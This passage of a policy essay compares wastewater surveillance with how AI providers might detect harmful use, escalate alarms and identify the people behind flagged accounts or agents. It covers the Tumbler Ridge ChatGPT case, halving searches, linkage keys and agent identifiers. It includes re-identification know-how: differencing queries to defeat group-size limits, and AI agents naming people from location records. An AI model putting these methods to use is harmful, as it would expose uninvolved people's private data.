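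Syracuse University, in New York State, had a stricter rule in autumn 2020. It directed dormitory residents to take a test whenever its laboratory found any trace of the virus in their sewage or somebody in the building tested positive. *High Sensitivity and Specificity of Dormitory-Level Wastewater Surveillance for COVID-19* (Godinez, Hill and colleagues, 2022) compared 324 sewage samples from 16 residential locations with the cases the university diagnosed. It also calculated how a higher threshold, above 5 copies of the viral gene per millilitre, would have performed.

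| Sewage result | Period for finding a case | Share of locations with a case that it detected | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace | Same day | 95% | 20% |
| Any trace | Within 7 days | 73% | 50% |
| More than 5 copies per ml | Same day | 76% | 30% |
| More than 5 copies per ml | Within 7 days | 48% | 59% |

Syracuse's laboratory found at least a trace in 156 samples, or 48%. A trigger that goes off for almost half the samples does little to distinguish between buildings. The higher threshold would have reduced this to 100 samples but missed more of the buildings with cases.

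Not every apparent false alarm was false. Godinez and colleagues suspect that students who had recovered were still shedding the virus, and the university may have failed to diagnose some who were infected. Other features of the study make the sewage results look better than they were. A longer period gives more time for a case to turn up by coincidence, which probably explains part of the rise from 20% to 50%. Students in buildings where the sewage tested negative also had less reason to get tested, so some cases that sewage testing missed may be missing from the data.

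Tests at one school in Jefferson County, New York, did somewhat better, with a positive predictive value of 59% to 78% for cases within a week, depending on how much virus was in the sample (Larsen, 2024). But as Godinez and colleagues point out, this value depends so heavily on how common the disease is that it should not be compared between places. COVID-19 was common in all three places, unlike most of the AI hazards that would justify identifying someone.

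The universities could accept alarms that were wrong half the time because a false alarm meant little more than a swab for a healthy student. More serious consequences, such as ten days in Syracuse's isolation dormitory, came only after a person tested positive. Some other universities imposed a serious consequence on weaker evidence by locking down whole dormitories as soon as they found the virus in the sewage.

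Reading a person's AI conversations is harder to justify on weak evidence than testing students was. The students knew they were being tested, and the tests usually gave a clear answer within days. An investigator could read months of conversations without the account holder ever learning of it, and still not reach a conclusion.

### How many accounts to examine for each real case

A simple calculation helps to compare possible triggers. Let n be the number of accounts that investigators would examine after an alarm, and p the probability that the alarm is real. After 100 such alarms they would have examined 100n accounts and found 100p real cases. The number of accounts examined per real case is therefore

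n / p.

Suppose an alarm comes from a cluster of 400 accounts and has a 5% chance of being real. If investigators open all of them, they will examine, on average, 400 / 0.05 = 8,000 accounts for each real alarm. If they first find a second source that raises the probability to 60%, and narrow the cluster to 12 accounts without opening any, they will examine 12 / 0.6 = 20 accounts for each real alarm.

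| | 5% chance of being real | 60% chance of being real |
|---|---|---|
| **400 accounts** | 8,000 | 667 |
| **12 accounts** | 240 | 20 |

In this example, narrowing the cluster reduces the cost by a factor of 33 and confirming the alarm reduces it by a factor of 12, but both are harder to do than they seem.

To raise the chance that an alarm is real from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 60% (odds of 3 to 2), a confirming second source must be 28.5 times as likely to appear when the alarm is real as when it is false. For example, if complaints from water companies accompany 80% of real attacks, they can accompany no more than about 3% of false alarms. The provider would also miss the 20% of real attacks that drew no complaints, unless it had another way to confirm them.

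The narrowing may also leave out the culprit's account. If the 12 accounts include the culprit's in only 80% of real cases, 12 / (0.6 × 0.8) = 25 accounts are identified for each culprit found, which is still far fewer than 8,000.

The LSU figures show how many people one university was willing to test to find those infected. If every resident took the test, LSU tested roughly 340 to 690 people for each alarm that led to at least one infected person. For each infected student it found in 2021–22, it tested about 20 to 40 people. A university might reasonably accept those numbers for a swab during a pandemic, but they would be much harder to justify if each test meant reading a student's private messages.

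The more severe the suspected harm, the more accounts a provider can justify examining per real case found. Let B be the benefit of finding a real case and c the harm done by examining one uninvolved account, measured in the same units. Examining the cluster is worthwhile if pB is greater than nc, or equivalently if n / p is less than B / c. A provider might decide that stopping a spammer is worth examining 50 accounts and stopping the release of a pathogen is worth examining 5,000. The narrowed but unconfirmed alarm, at 240 accounts per real case, would then justify a search in the pathogen case but not in the spam case. The original alarm, at 8,000, would justify neither search.

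This reasoning is dangerous because a large enough B can justify almost any search. A biological attack could kill millions of people, so a provider could argue that it should open every account in a cluster on a 0.1% suspicion. The trigger should therefore require a second source, however severe the hazard. The estimate of p is also least certain for the rarest hazards, because the provider has seen so few real cases. If it thinks p is 5% and the truth is 0.5%, it will open an average of 80,000 accounts per real case instead of 8,000.

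Confirming an alarm also takes time, and a provider facing something that doubles every hour can't wait a day for a water company to check its records. In the meantime, it can apply a temporary measure to everyone, such as blocking the suspicious type of login, and lift it if the alarm proves false.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The best-known dispute over an AI company's trigger began with one ChatGPT account rather than an aggregate signal from a group, so it tests only the decision to identify and report someone.

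On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to Van Dort's *Closing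 the Reporting Gap*, a legal commentary that draws on press reports.

British Columbia gives a less flattering account in a lawsuit it filed in California in September 2026. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. The conversations remain secret, and OpenAI has declined to give them to the province. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce related documents. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a reasonable reviewer would have called the police in June 2025.

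After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, even though it had a system for recognising people it had banned. The ban had protected OpenAI's service, at least for a while, but had not addressed the danger she posed. When the hazard is a person, the only useful action may be one that someone outside the company has to take.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria and no longer expected a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago". Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April 2026 for not alerting the police.

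If work on the new criteria began several months before the letter, it probably began before the shooting but after OpenAI had banned the account. This timing suggests that a provider that lowers its threshold should review the serious cases it decided under the old one. O'Leary does not mention such a review.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the current procedure in more detail:

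1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including earlier behaviour, and may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. For a small number of cases that might involve serious harm in the real world, a deeper investigation assesses the risk against structured criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

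This procedure has a low threshold for a person to read an account and a high one for telling the police. That order is reasonable, since a police visit can do much more damage than a reviewer bound by confidentiality. But the threshold for reading also deserves attention, because an automated flag on one account is enough for a member of staff to read it. In a two-stage system for agents, that flag would not be enough by itself.

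The wording also changed. O'Leary referred to imminent *planning* when explaining the 2025 decision, while the April policy refers to imminent *risk*. Planning usually leaves something specific in a conversation, such as a date or a weapon, whereas reviewers can infer risk from a pattern. A risk standard therefore lets them catch people who never spell out a plan, but it also makes it harder to check whether they applied the standard consistently. The policy still says "imminent", even though about eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. If OpenAI would now refer the same account, it must either have seen something in June that suggested violence was close or be using the word loosely.

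### Arguments over the threshold

The best argument for a lower threshold is that a provider has only some of the evidence. When OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss claims by victims and their families, it argued that the shooting involved local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Those same places might have provided a second source of evidence. OpenAI's reviewers and software both relied on the same conversations, so their agreement was weak confirmation. The police, unlike the company, could have checked whether the person owned a gun or had threatened anyone. On this view, a provider should not need strong evidence before making a referral, because the referral is what allows evidence from different sources to be combined.

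British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit, claiming that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That may be true, but nobody knows what the police would have done with the information or whether it would still have mattered eight months later. The case also came to public attention because of how it ended. Judging the threshold fairly would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and led to nothing. OpenAI made a terrible mistake if there were three, but its decision is much harder to criticise if there were 3,000.

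Rare events make over-reporting a serious problem even when reviewers are careful. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom will commit a serious attack this year. Its reviewers refer 40 of the 50 to the police, and wrongly refer only 1 in 100,000 of everyone else. The police will receive about 5,040 names, 40 of them real attackers. Each referral concerns a single account, so n is 1 and the number of people identified for each real attacker is 1 / p, or about 126. These numbers are invented, and real reviewers are probably less accurate.

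A needless referral can do harm. Van Dort notes that a visit from the police can startle people and escalate. Many users write about violence because they are frightened, unwell or working on a novel. Some of them will stop seeking help from a chatbot, or from anyone, if they think it may lead to a police visit.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026. It says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many led to arrests or charges, which countries were involved or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Nobody outside the company can estimate p without the outcomes.

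One of the two news reports that OpenAI offered in support shows how hard the outcomes may be to classify. A Brazilian farmer was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or jailed a man who would never have acted. Either way, a company that reports someone should send both sides of the conversation, since a threat can read differently if the chatbot encouraged it or the user was making up a story.

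Van Dort proposes requiring companies to send serious threats to a central tipline, where independent experts, rather than the companies, would make the final decision about whether to involve the police. Van Dort models this on the tipline for child sexual exploitation run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. The experts would see cases from every company, so they could apply one standard and learn from many more outcomes than any single company has.

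The experts could receive too many reports, however. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the child-exploitation tipline in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its referrals over violence. Software can often recognise illegal images by matching them to known ones, but violent intentions can't be matched this way. If the law fined companies for failing to report but never for reporting too much, they would have good reason to report every doubtful conversation. The experts would then face the same false alarms while knowing less about the user. Van Dort accepts that a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

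A company could keep the decision and still make it easier to check. LSU's numerical trigger left little room for argument, but OpenAI's criteria depend on judgement, as they probably must, which makes the fifth condition more important. One named person should sign each decision, including any not to refer someone, and record the evidence for and against each condition being met. If British Columbia's allegation is right, the reviewers and the leadership disagreed about the most important decision in the case, and a signed record would show who overruled whom and why.

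OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing particular figures. The reports would be most useful if they gave the number of accounts at each step of the procedure and what happened after each referral. The company should also check the cases it chose not to refer, just as LSU would have had to test residents of some dormitories whose sewage was clean to learn what its trigger missed. OpenAI could do this without telling the police about anyone, by checking its records for the names of people charged with serious attacks. It found the shooter's second account in much the same way.

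## Finding the source within the group

A provider that has decided to search knows only that the responsible account is somewhere in a group of perhaps 1,024. It could read all of the accounts, but that would expose 1,023 customers who had done nothing wrong. Health officials who detect a virus at a wastewater treatment plant have a similar problem. They can't look up who is infected, so they test smaller and smaller parts of the population it serves.

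### Searching upstream

Waste from each building follows a single route to the treatment plant, through a small branch sewer, then a main, then a trunk sewer. Because the pipes only merge on the way down, a sample from any manhole shows whether the source is upstream.

Larson, Berman and Nourinejad (2020), in *Sampling manholes to home in on SARS-CoV-2 infections*, worked out which manholes to open. They imagined a town with no known COVID-19 cases until the virus turns up at the plant. Their method has five steps:

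1. Give each manhole a probability that the infected household drains into it first, based for example on how many people live nearby.
2. For each pipe, add up the probabilities of all the manholes upstream.
3. Open a manhole on the pipe whose total is closest to 50%, and test the sewage.
4. If the test is positive, rule out everything downstream. If it is negative, rule out everything upstream.
5. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeat.

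The search is adaptive, so each result determines which manhole to sample next. Larson and colleagues tested it on a computer model of part of the sewers of Marlborough, Massachusetts, with 844 manholes. Across 100 simulated infections, it needed 7 to 11 samples to find the infected household, with an average of about 9. A second version, which looks for the most infected neighbourhood, needed 4 to 7. They expect that searches will often finish within 5 to 10 samples, few enough to complete in a day.

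A good initial guess speeds up the search. When two districts were together assigned a 75% probability of containing the infection, the average number of samples needed fell to 7.7, but the longest search rose from 11 samples to 13 because the infection was sometimes elsewhere. A provider that began by suspecting newly opened accounts would face the same trade-off.

These simulations assumed that a crew could test samples beside the manhole, but no such test was available yet. Laboratories at the time took one to two weeks to return a result, so testing nine samples one after another would have taken about two months even at one week each.

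The ideal search of the 1,024 accounts takes ten steps, because each step halves the number left and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An analyst first splits the accounts into two groups of 512 and checks one for the suspicious pattern. If the pattern is there, the analyst keeps that group, and if not, the other one. The analyst then splits the remaining group in the same way until one account is left. Doubling the number of accounts adds only one step.

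A provider needs halving less than a sewer crew does, because its software can check every account in seconds. If it knows exactly what to look for, it should search all the accounts and return only the matching account's code. Halving is more useful when analysts can recognise the pattern only in a summary of many conversations, as with Clio, and want to avoid reading individual conversations until the end.

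Halving can also identify an individual without anyone deciding to move from the aggregate stage to the identification stage. Each of the ten questions is about a group, but the answers together single out one account. If the software refused to report on fewer than 20 accounts, the search would stop after five halvings, with 32 accounts left. An analyst could still ask for the total from all 32 and the total from 31 of them, then subtract to get the remaining account's figure. A size limit therefore works only if the software also checks each question against earlier ones.

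### How the search goes wrong

Halving works only if there is one source. If there may be several, finding the pattern in one half does not clear the other, so the analyst has to test both halves of every group that tests positive. The number of tests grows quickly in the worst case, where the sources are spread as widely as possible.

| Sources among 1,024 accounts | Most tests needed |
|---|---|
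| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 20 | 262 |
| 100 | 854 |

With 100 sources, searching by repeatedly halving the group could take almost as many tests as checking every account separately. A fraudster with hundreds of accounts might therefore be easy to notice in the group data but take many tests to trace this way.

The second version of Larson and colleagues' method handles several sources by following the larger share of the virus at each step, but it can miss the largest source. Suppose 300 households on one side of town produce 60% of the virus and a single household on the other side produces 40%. The method would search the side producing 60% and discard the household that sheds the most.

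An intermittent source causes a different kind of failure. An infected person may use the toilet once in the morning and not again until the evening, and a sample taken in between would wrongly rule out their street. Let q be the chance that a test detects the source when it is in the group. The source is in the tested half about half the time, so the chance that all ten steps go the right way is

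((1 + q) / 2)¹⁰.

A test that is right 90% of the time gives a 60% chance of finding the source, but the chance is 6% when q = 0.5.

In practice, q can be low. *Building-Level Detection Threshold of SARS-CoV-2 in Wastewater* (Rondeau, Rose and colleagues, 2023) compared sewage from two dormitories at Barnard College in New York with nasal tests that students took twice a week. Sewage testing detected two of 11 single cases, or 18%, but all three instances of two cases at once. The sample is small, but if q were 18%, a ten-step search would succeed about once in 200 attempts.

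If q is 0.5, testing each half up to three times before ruling it out raises the chance of success from 6% to 52%, provided that the misses are unrelated. The University of California, San Diego, adopted a rule of this kind. *Optimizing campus-wide COVID-19 test notifications with interpretable wastewater time-series features* (Lin, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2023) found that only 54.7% of 170 positive student tests coincided with a positive sewage sample from the same building's manhole that day. The best predictor of an infection was a positive sample on at least three of the past seven days. The university began sending email alerts only after three positive days, then cut this to two when the faster Omicron variant arrived.

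AI logs have an advantage over wastewater sampling because a provider can search them repeatedly until it deletes them. A sewer crew has to catch the virus as it passes, but an agent that was active for only ten minutes will still be in the logs days later.

### Two searches on the ground

In August 2020, the University of Arizona tested the sewage from one dormitory for the coronavirus. All 311 residents had tested negative before moving in. Samples from 18 and 20 August were negative, but one from 25 August contained the virus. The next day the university took five more samples, all positive, and gave rapid tests to 270 residents. One tested positive but had no symptoms. Another resident, who felt ill, tested positive at the campus clinic the same day. Both moved into isolation.

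The sewage tested negative on the next two days, which suggested the source had gone. But on 29 August it tested positive again, and a repeat laboratory test identified a third infected student, whose rapid test had been negative. A recovered student who had just returned may have added to the signal. After the third student left, the sewage tested negative for two days and the university stopped testing.

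The search quickly found three people. It was unusually easy because the manhole served only that building, so sewage tests could identify the building and swabs could then identify the people. Trusting a negative result can be dangerous, since the sewage tested negative on two days when the third student was still living there.

The university could have tested fewer people. A scale in slides by Gerba (2021), a microbiologist at the university, matches the response to the amount of virus, from disinfection up to testing all residents. For the level measured on 25 August, the response is to test a random 40% of residents. That would have spared about 190 residents a swab, but with three people infected, it would have missed all three about 22% of the time.

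The Wisconsin search took much longer. In January 2022, scientists found an unusual version of the COVID-19 virus in sewage from a city's main treatment plant, which served more than 100,000 people. It descended from a strain that had last circulated in the state in early 2021, but it had mutations like those of Omicron. *Tracing the origin of SARS-CoV-2 omicron-like spike sequences* (Shafer, Bobholz and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers followed the virus up the pipes from the plant to one district and then to individual manholes. By June they had reached a company with about 30 employees. Only one of the building's two sewer lines carried the virus, and that line served six toilets.

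Narrowing 100,000 people to 30 would take about 12 steps if each step halved the group exactly. But the team sampled about 50 manholes, according to MIT Technology Review's *How scientists traced a mysterious covid case back to six toilets*. They followed false leads, and at one point asked owners at a dog park for their dogs' droppings in case the virus came from an animal.

The search was possible because the virus had a genetic signature that nobody else in the city was shedding and because the signal was very strong. The signature distinguished the virus from those in ordinary COVID-19 cases. Samples from the building reached 2.7 billion copies of the viral genome per litre, about 300 times the previous record among more than 12,000 samples in the state. A source of ordinary strength might have been undetectable at the plant.

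Even so, the team did not find the person. Health officials offered nasal swabs to everyone at the company, and the 19 people who accepted all tested negative. Shafer and colleagues think the virus came from one person with a long infection. That person may have declined the test, or the infection may have been confined to the gut, where a nasal swab would miss it. The researchers did not yet have approval to test stool. The signal faded in January 2023, after 13 months.

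An AI provider may find itself in the same position as the Wisconsin officials, having traced a signal to a company and a group of people it has no power to test. The officials consulted an outside bioethicist, concealed the city's name and kept the testing voluntary. This restraint was reasonable for a virus not known to be spreading, but it would be harder to accept if the company's AI agents were attacking water supplies.

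### When a small group stops being anonymous

A colleague who knew that one of the thirty employees had been ill for a year might have guessed who it was. As with the emergency-room records, details that name nobody can identify someone when combined, so no fixed group size guarantees anonymity. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 accounts, of which 2% have operators in Norway and 5% have operators who write accounting software. If those traits are unrelated, an outsider who knows that the operator has both should expect to find 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1 match.

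In *Near-source wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2, norovirus, influenza virus and RSV*, Bullen, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2025) tested sewage at five British sites, including an office, a museum and a care home, that served between about 50 and 2,150 people a day. They could link some detections to local events such as staff sickness. The office had 80 to 110 staff, so a manager there would probably have known who was off sick that week.

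Larger groups do not always protect anonymity either. A public health report posted by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes a sewage sample in Illinois that tested positive for measles in September 2025. Officials knew of only one patient in the region at the time, a child whose home and hospital were both in the area the sample covered. The sample was anonymous when the laboratory tested it, but anyone who knew about the child could guess the probable source.

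Researchers can also reveal too much about the person they are trying to find. The Hospitalist reports that Marc Johnson, a virologist who worked on the Wisconsin search, described on Twitter the probable source of another unusual virus, including the person's likely home city, workplace and medical problem. Johnson reasonably argued that people exposed to a deadly disease should be told, but those three facts might be enough for colleagues to identify the person.

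Health officials have long known that tracing an infection to one person can harm that person. Distillations' *The Murky Ethics of Wastewater Surveillance* (2023) describes a search in British Columbia, published in 1959, that followed typhoid bacteria through roadside drains to a 59-year-old woman. The search helped stop the disease, but she lost her job handling food, had her gall bladder removed, apparently under pressure, and became "a social pariah". Brendan Moore, an English health official who had traced a similar infection to the wife of an ice cream seller, wrote in 1948 that it was probably unwise to trace an infection to one person except during an outbreak.

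AI is making this kind of identification cheaper. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave AI agents simulated location records based on the real home and work addresses of 43 Swiss volunteers. The agents searched public websites and registers and correctly named 18 people, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. They gave only one wrong name. Searches could fail at large blocks of flats, because too many people shared the address. Thees and colleagues describe a similar study from 2007, in which software named about 5% of 172 drivers. A provider that sets a minimum number of accounts for a safe group today should expect that number to rise.

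Public data can't be withdrawn when methods for analyzing them improve. *Detecting SARS-CoV-2 cryptic lineages using publicly available whole genome wastewater sequencing data* reports 18 unusual lineages like the one in Wisconsin, found in sewage sequences that other laboratories had shared.

### From a cluster to a legal person

A search for the person behind an AI agent has five stages, and each needs a record that somebody made beforehand.

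| Stage | Record that must already exist | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | The summary, and a list of the coded entries in it | The provider's monitoring team |
| Account | The linkage key from each code to an account | The provider, unless it has given the key to someone else |
| Agent session | A log of one run, with its instructions, commands and results | The provider, or the business that runs the agent software |
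| Operator | A record of which employee or end customer started that run | Often a business customer |
| Legal person | Proof of identity, a payment record or a company registration | A bank, an identity-checking company or a public register |

The search is most likely to fail between the session and the operator. Suppose the agents trying to log in to water companies all belong to one account, held by a firm that sells an AI assistant to 5,000 small businesses. The provider can see the account and the commands, but only the firm knows which customer gave the instruction. If the firm kept no record, the search ends there, much as the Wisconsin search ended at six toilets. If a thief was using a customer's password, the record will identify the customer instead of the thief.

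The records also have to be kept until investigators can read them. If the alarm comes ten days after the first attempt, confirming it takes a week and obtaining legal permission takes another two weeks, the investigators will open the log on day 31. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days will already have deleted the record of that attempt. It could instead preserve the relevant logs when the alarm goes off, without letting anyone read them, and delete them if the alarm proves false.

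### Who should hold the linkage key

The provider's four main choices are to destroy the linkage key, keep it, store it with a third party, or lock it so that it can be used only after a set number of matches.

**Destroying the key** gives the strongest privacy, and the United States once did this with HIV. In 1988, CDC began testing blood left over from routine newborn screening. HIV antibodies in a baby's blood show that the mother is infected. Laboratories removed the names before testing, so the survey could include nearly every birth in the participating states without asking for consent, which made the count unusually complete. At the time, doctors could do little for an infected mother or her baby.

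In 1994, a trial found that giving the drug zidovudine to mothers during pregnancy and labour, and to their babies after birth, cut the share of babies infected with HIV from about 25% to 8%. Roughly 7,000 women with HIV were giving birth in the United States each year. Laboratories were now finding evidence of a treatable infection but had no way to tell the mother. After a fierce argument in Congress and the press, CDC suspended the survey in May 1995. New York later began testing all newborns by name.

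The survey's defenders made a good case that offering every pregnant woman a test would protect more babies than telling mothers afterwards, because most of the drug's benefit came from treatment before birth. Suspending the survey also deprived the country of its best count. Still, identification could have helped some families, for instance by warning mothers not to breastfeed. If nobody can recover the key, the policy can't be changed when a remedy appears. Likewise, a provider that destroyed its key couldn't warn a customer whose agent had been hijacked.

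**Keeping the key** is the quickest option. The provider can trace an alarm to an account within minutes, which matters if the harm doubles every hour. This option also needs no new institution. But, as with the linked version of Clio, only the provider's own rules would protect its customers.

**A third party** could hold the key instead, as health departments do for CDC's emergency-room data, and use it only when the escalation trigger was met. But the provider would still have its own logs. If a coded entry records 4,217 commands at 3:02 a.m., an employee can search the logs for those numbers and find out whose entry it is. The coded data would have to leave out such details, or an auditor would have to check who searched the logs. The third party would also need to be available at night and on weekends, and would be an attractive target for thieves.

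**A match threshold** enforces part of the rule mathematically. Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021. Before uploading photographs to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, an iPhone would compare them with a list of known child abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. A staff member would then look at copies of the matching images and, if they were illegal, report the account to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

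The lock used a method called secret sharing. It takes two points to determine a straight line, and in the same way it takes 30 points to determine a curve described by 30 numbers. One of those numbers can be a secret key, and 29 points reveal nothing about that key. Each matching photograph would give Apple one point. With 30 points, Apple could work out the key and unlock the matching images, but not the rest of the library.

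Apple chose a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion a year. Raising the threshold sharply reduces the number of innocent accounts opened. Suppose a million innocent accounts each get an average of two false matches a year, at random. A threshold of one match would open about 865,000 accounts, a threshold of five about 53,000, and a threshold of ten about 46.

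These figures assume that errors are independent, which is more plausible for photographs than for conversations. Software that wrongly flags one page of a crime novel will probably flag the next 40, so the novelist would exceed any reasonable threshold. Someone who asks only once for help with a pathogen would never reach it. A provider could set the threshold at one for the most serious hazards, but then a single chance error would be enough to reach it.

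Critics of Apple's plan objected that governments could make the company add other images to the list, such as political cartoons, without users being able to tell. Apple delayed the system within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. The threshold set how much evidence Apple needed but did not restrict what counted as evidence, so a provider that adopted a threshold would also need outsiders to inspect its list of hazards.

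A provider could combine these designs. The same mathematics can split a linkage key between the provider, an independent body and a court, so that any two of them can reconstruct it together. The provider could not act alone, and the key could still be recovered if one share were lost. This is probably more complex than necessary for ordinary faults and spam.

### Diagnosis without names

Investigators often need to know what went wrong before they need to know who was involved, and knowing what went wrong may be enough. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether engineers can use the record of an agent's work (its trace) for repairs without learning who the customer is. In one example, an agent should have returned 64 records belonging to customer A but returned 16 belonging to customer B. An engineer needs to see that the customers differ, but not who they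 are.

The study ran 240 artificial tasks, 210 of them with a planted fault, and prepared each task's trace for sharing in 15 ways. A repair program then tried to fix the fault using only the shared version, while an attacker tried to pick the right customer from a list of 32.

| What the shared trace contained | Faulty tasks with a correct result, out of 210 | Customers identified, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
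| Text with recognisable identifiers blacked out | 140 | 225 |
| Statements such as "no record belongs to the customer who asked" | 210 | 0 |
| Codes that stay the same within a task and change afterwards | 210 | 0 |

Blacking out names removed the comparison that the repair program needed, but left the customer's email address in an encoded form that the attacker could read. The other two methods, codes and statements, kept the comparison and hid the name. A second repair program, written independently, fixed all 42 of its faulty tasks with the codes and 39 with the statements.

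The zeros offer limited reassurance because Xu and colleagues designed the codes to cover the same forms of identifier that the attacker searched for. When the attacker instead knew how many rows of data each customer had, it identified 97 of the 240 customers under each of the 15 methods. Removing seven counts from the statements version stopped this attack, and the original program still made all its repairs. Nobody tested whether the second program would work without those counts.

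The tasks were also simple and the faults artificial. Still, the results suggest that a provider could let outside engineers investigate a faulty release without giving them customers' names, if it first tests the shared traces against a determined attacker. Misuse is harder to address because the operator is at fault, and repairing the software won't remove their motive.

### An identifier for every agent

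The alternative to searching is to give each agent a traceable identifier from the start. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed that each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, carry an identifier linked to information about it. They thought the case was strongest for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for instance by making payments or contacting people, so their proposal is narrower than a register of everything people do with AI.

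Supporters of identifiers can argue that they work where group monitoring fails. A single agent that breaks into a power station may never trigger an alarm in the group data, but if it had to present an identifier to connect, the station would know whom to call. The station could also ask for a malfunctioning agent to be stopped at once, without waiting for a provider to notice a cluster. An identifier can follow a task from one company's model to another's, while each provider sees only its own part. It need not reveal a name, just as anyone can read a car's number plate but only certain people can look up the owner.

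Opponents can reply that a permanent identifier gradually reveals its owner even if nobody opens the register. De Montjoye and colleagues, cited by Thees and colleagues, found that four times and places were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records. An agent that books its owner's travel, orders medicine and answers email under one identifier would leave a much more detailed trail. In Xu and colleagues' tests, codes that stayed the same across tasks let an attacker link traces from the same customer and data perfectly, scoring 1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Changing the codes with each task lowered the score to between 0.5 and 0.96, depending on the type of work. A universal register would impose this risk on everyone, and criminals could still evade the register.

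The strength of both arguments depends on what the agent does. An agent that connects to a power station or moves money affects people who never agreed to deal with it, and they have a good claim to know that somebody is answerable, whereas one that helps its owner draft a letter affects hardly anyone else. A sensible compromise would require an identifier only when an agent acts on other people's systems, change it for each session, and leave the linkage key with the provider or a third party. The power station could then refuse any agent without an identifier and report one that misbehaved. It would still need somebody with the authority to use the key, and it would usually learn of an attack only after the agent had arrived.

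## Who has the legal power to identify

A health department has the legal power to demand a patient's name. No official has a comparable standing power to find out whose AI agent set off an alarm, though a provider can look through its own accounts. In the United States, the police would have to follow the ordinary rules for obtaining records in a criminal investigation. The Supreme Court tightened those rules in June 2026, in a case about a search that went from anonymous data to names in three steps.

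### How health departments get names

Every US state has a list of reportable diseases. Doctors and laboratories that find one must tell the health department who has it, whether or not the patient agrees. The states then send most of their case records to CDC without names.

The privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals and doctors give identifiable records, without the patient's consent, to an agency legally authorised to collect them for disease control. HIPAA only permits this disclosure, but state law makes it compulsory. HIPAA mainly covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to an AI provider, even one whose customers discuss their symptoms with a chatbot.

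Courts can review how officials use their powers. In 1900, San Francisco responded to suspected plague deaths by quarantining twelve blocks of Chinatown, drawing the boundary to exclude buildings occupied by white residents. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, a federal court ended the quarantine because it singled out Chinese residents and because confining more than 10,000 people together was more likely to spread plague than to stop it. A provider that slowed down every account in one country after an alarm might repeat the city's mistake, since a measure can be unfair even if it names nobody.

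The leading case on a government database of named patients is *Whalen v. Roe*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1977. New York required that the state health department receive a copy of every prescription for the most tightly controlled legal drugs, such as methadone and amphetamines, with the patient's name, address and age. About 100,000 forms arrived each month. Patients and doctors sued, partly because some patients feared that a leak would brand them as addicts. In the program's first 20 months, officials used the data in only two investigations of patients.

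The Court upheld the law anyway. It held that a state may try a reasonable measure without first proving that it is necessary. It also gave weight to the safeguards: the department locked the forms in a vault and destroyed them after five years, few employees could see the data, and leaking it was a crime. The Court did not decide how it would rule on a system with weaker security.

A government that wanted a register of AI users could cite *Whalen*, because the Court upheld a New York database that named everyone in it from the start and had helped catch very few people. But the forms recorded only a drug, a dose and a few personal details, which reveal far less than a year of someone's conversations with an AI system. The decision better supports a narrow, tightly secured database than a general one.

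Knowing a person's name doesn't guarantee that they will talk to health officials. Lash, Moonan and colleagues studied contact tracing by 14 US health agencies in 2020 and found that two-thirds of people with COVID-19 either could not be reached or named no contacts. Officials can sometimes apply legal pressure. In July 2020, Rockland County, New York, subpoenaed eight people who had refused to speak to tracers after a party, and threatened fines of $2,000 a day. But a county can't do that to thousands of people, so tracing depends mostly on trust.

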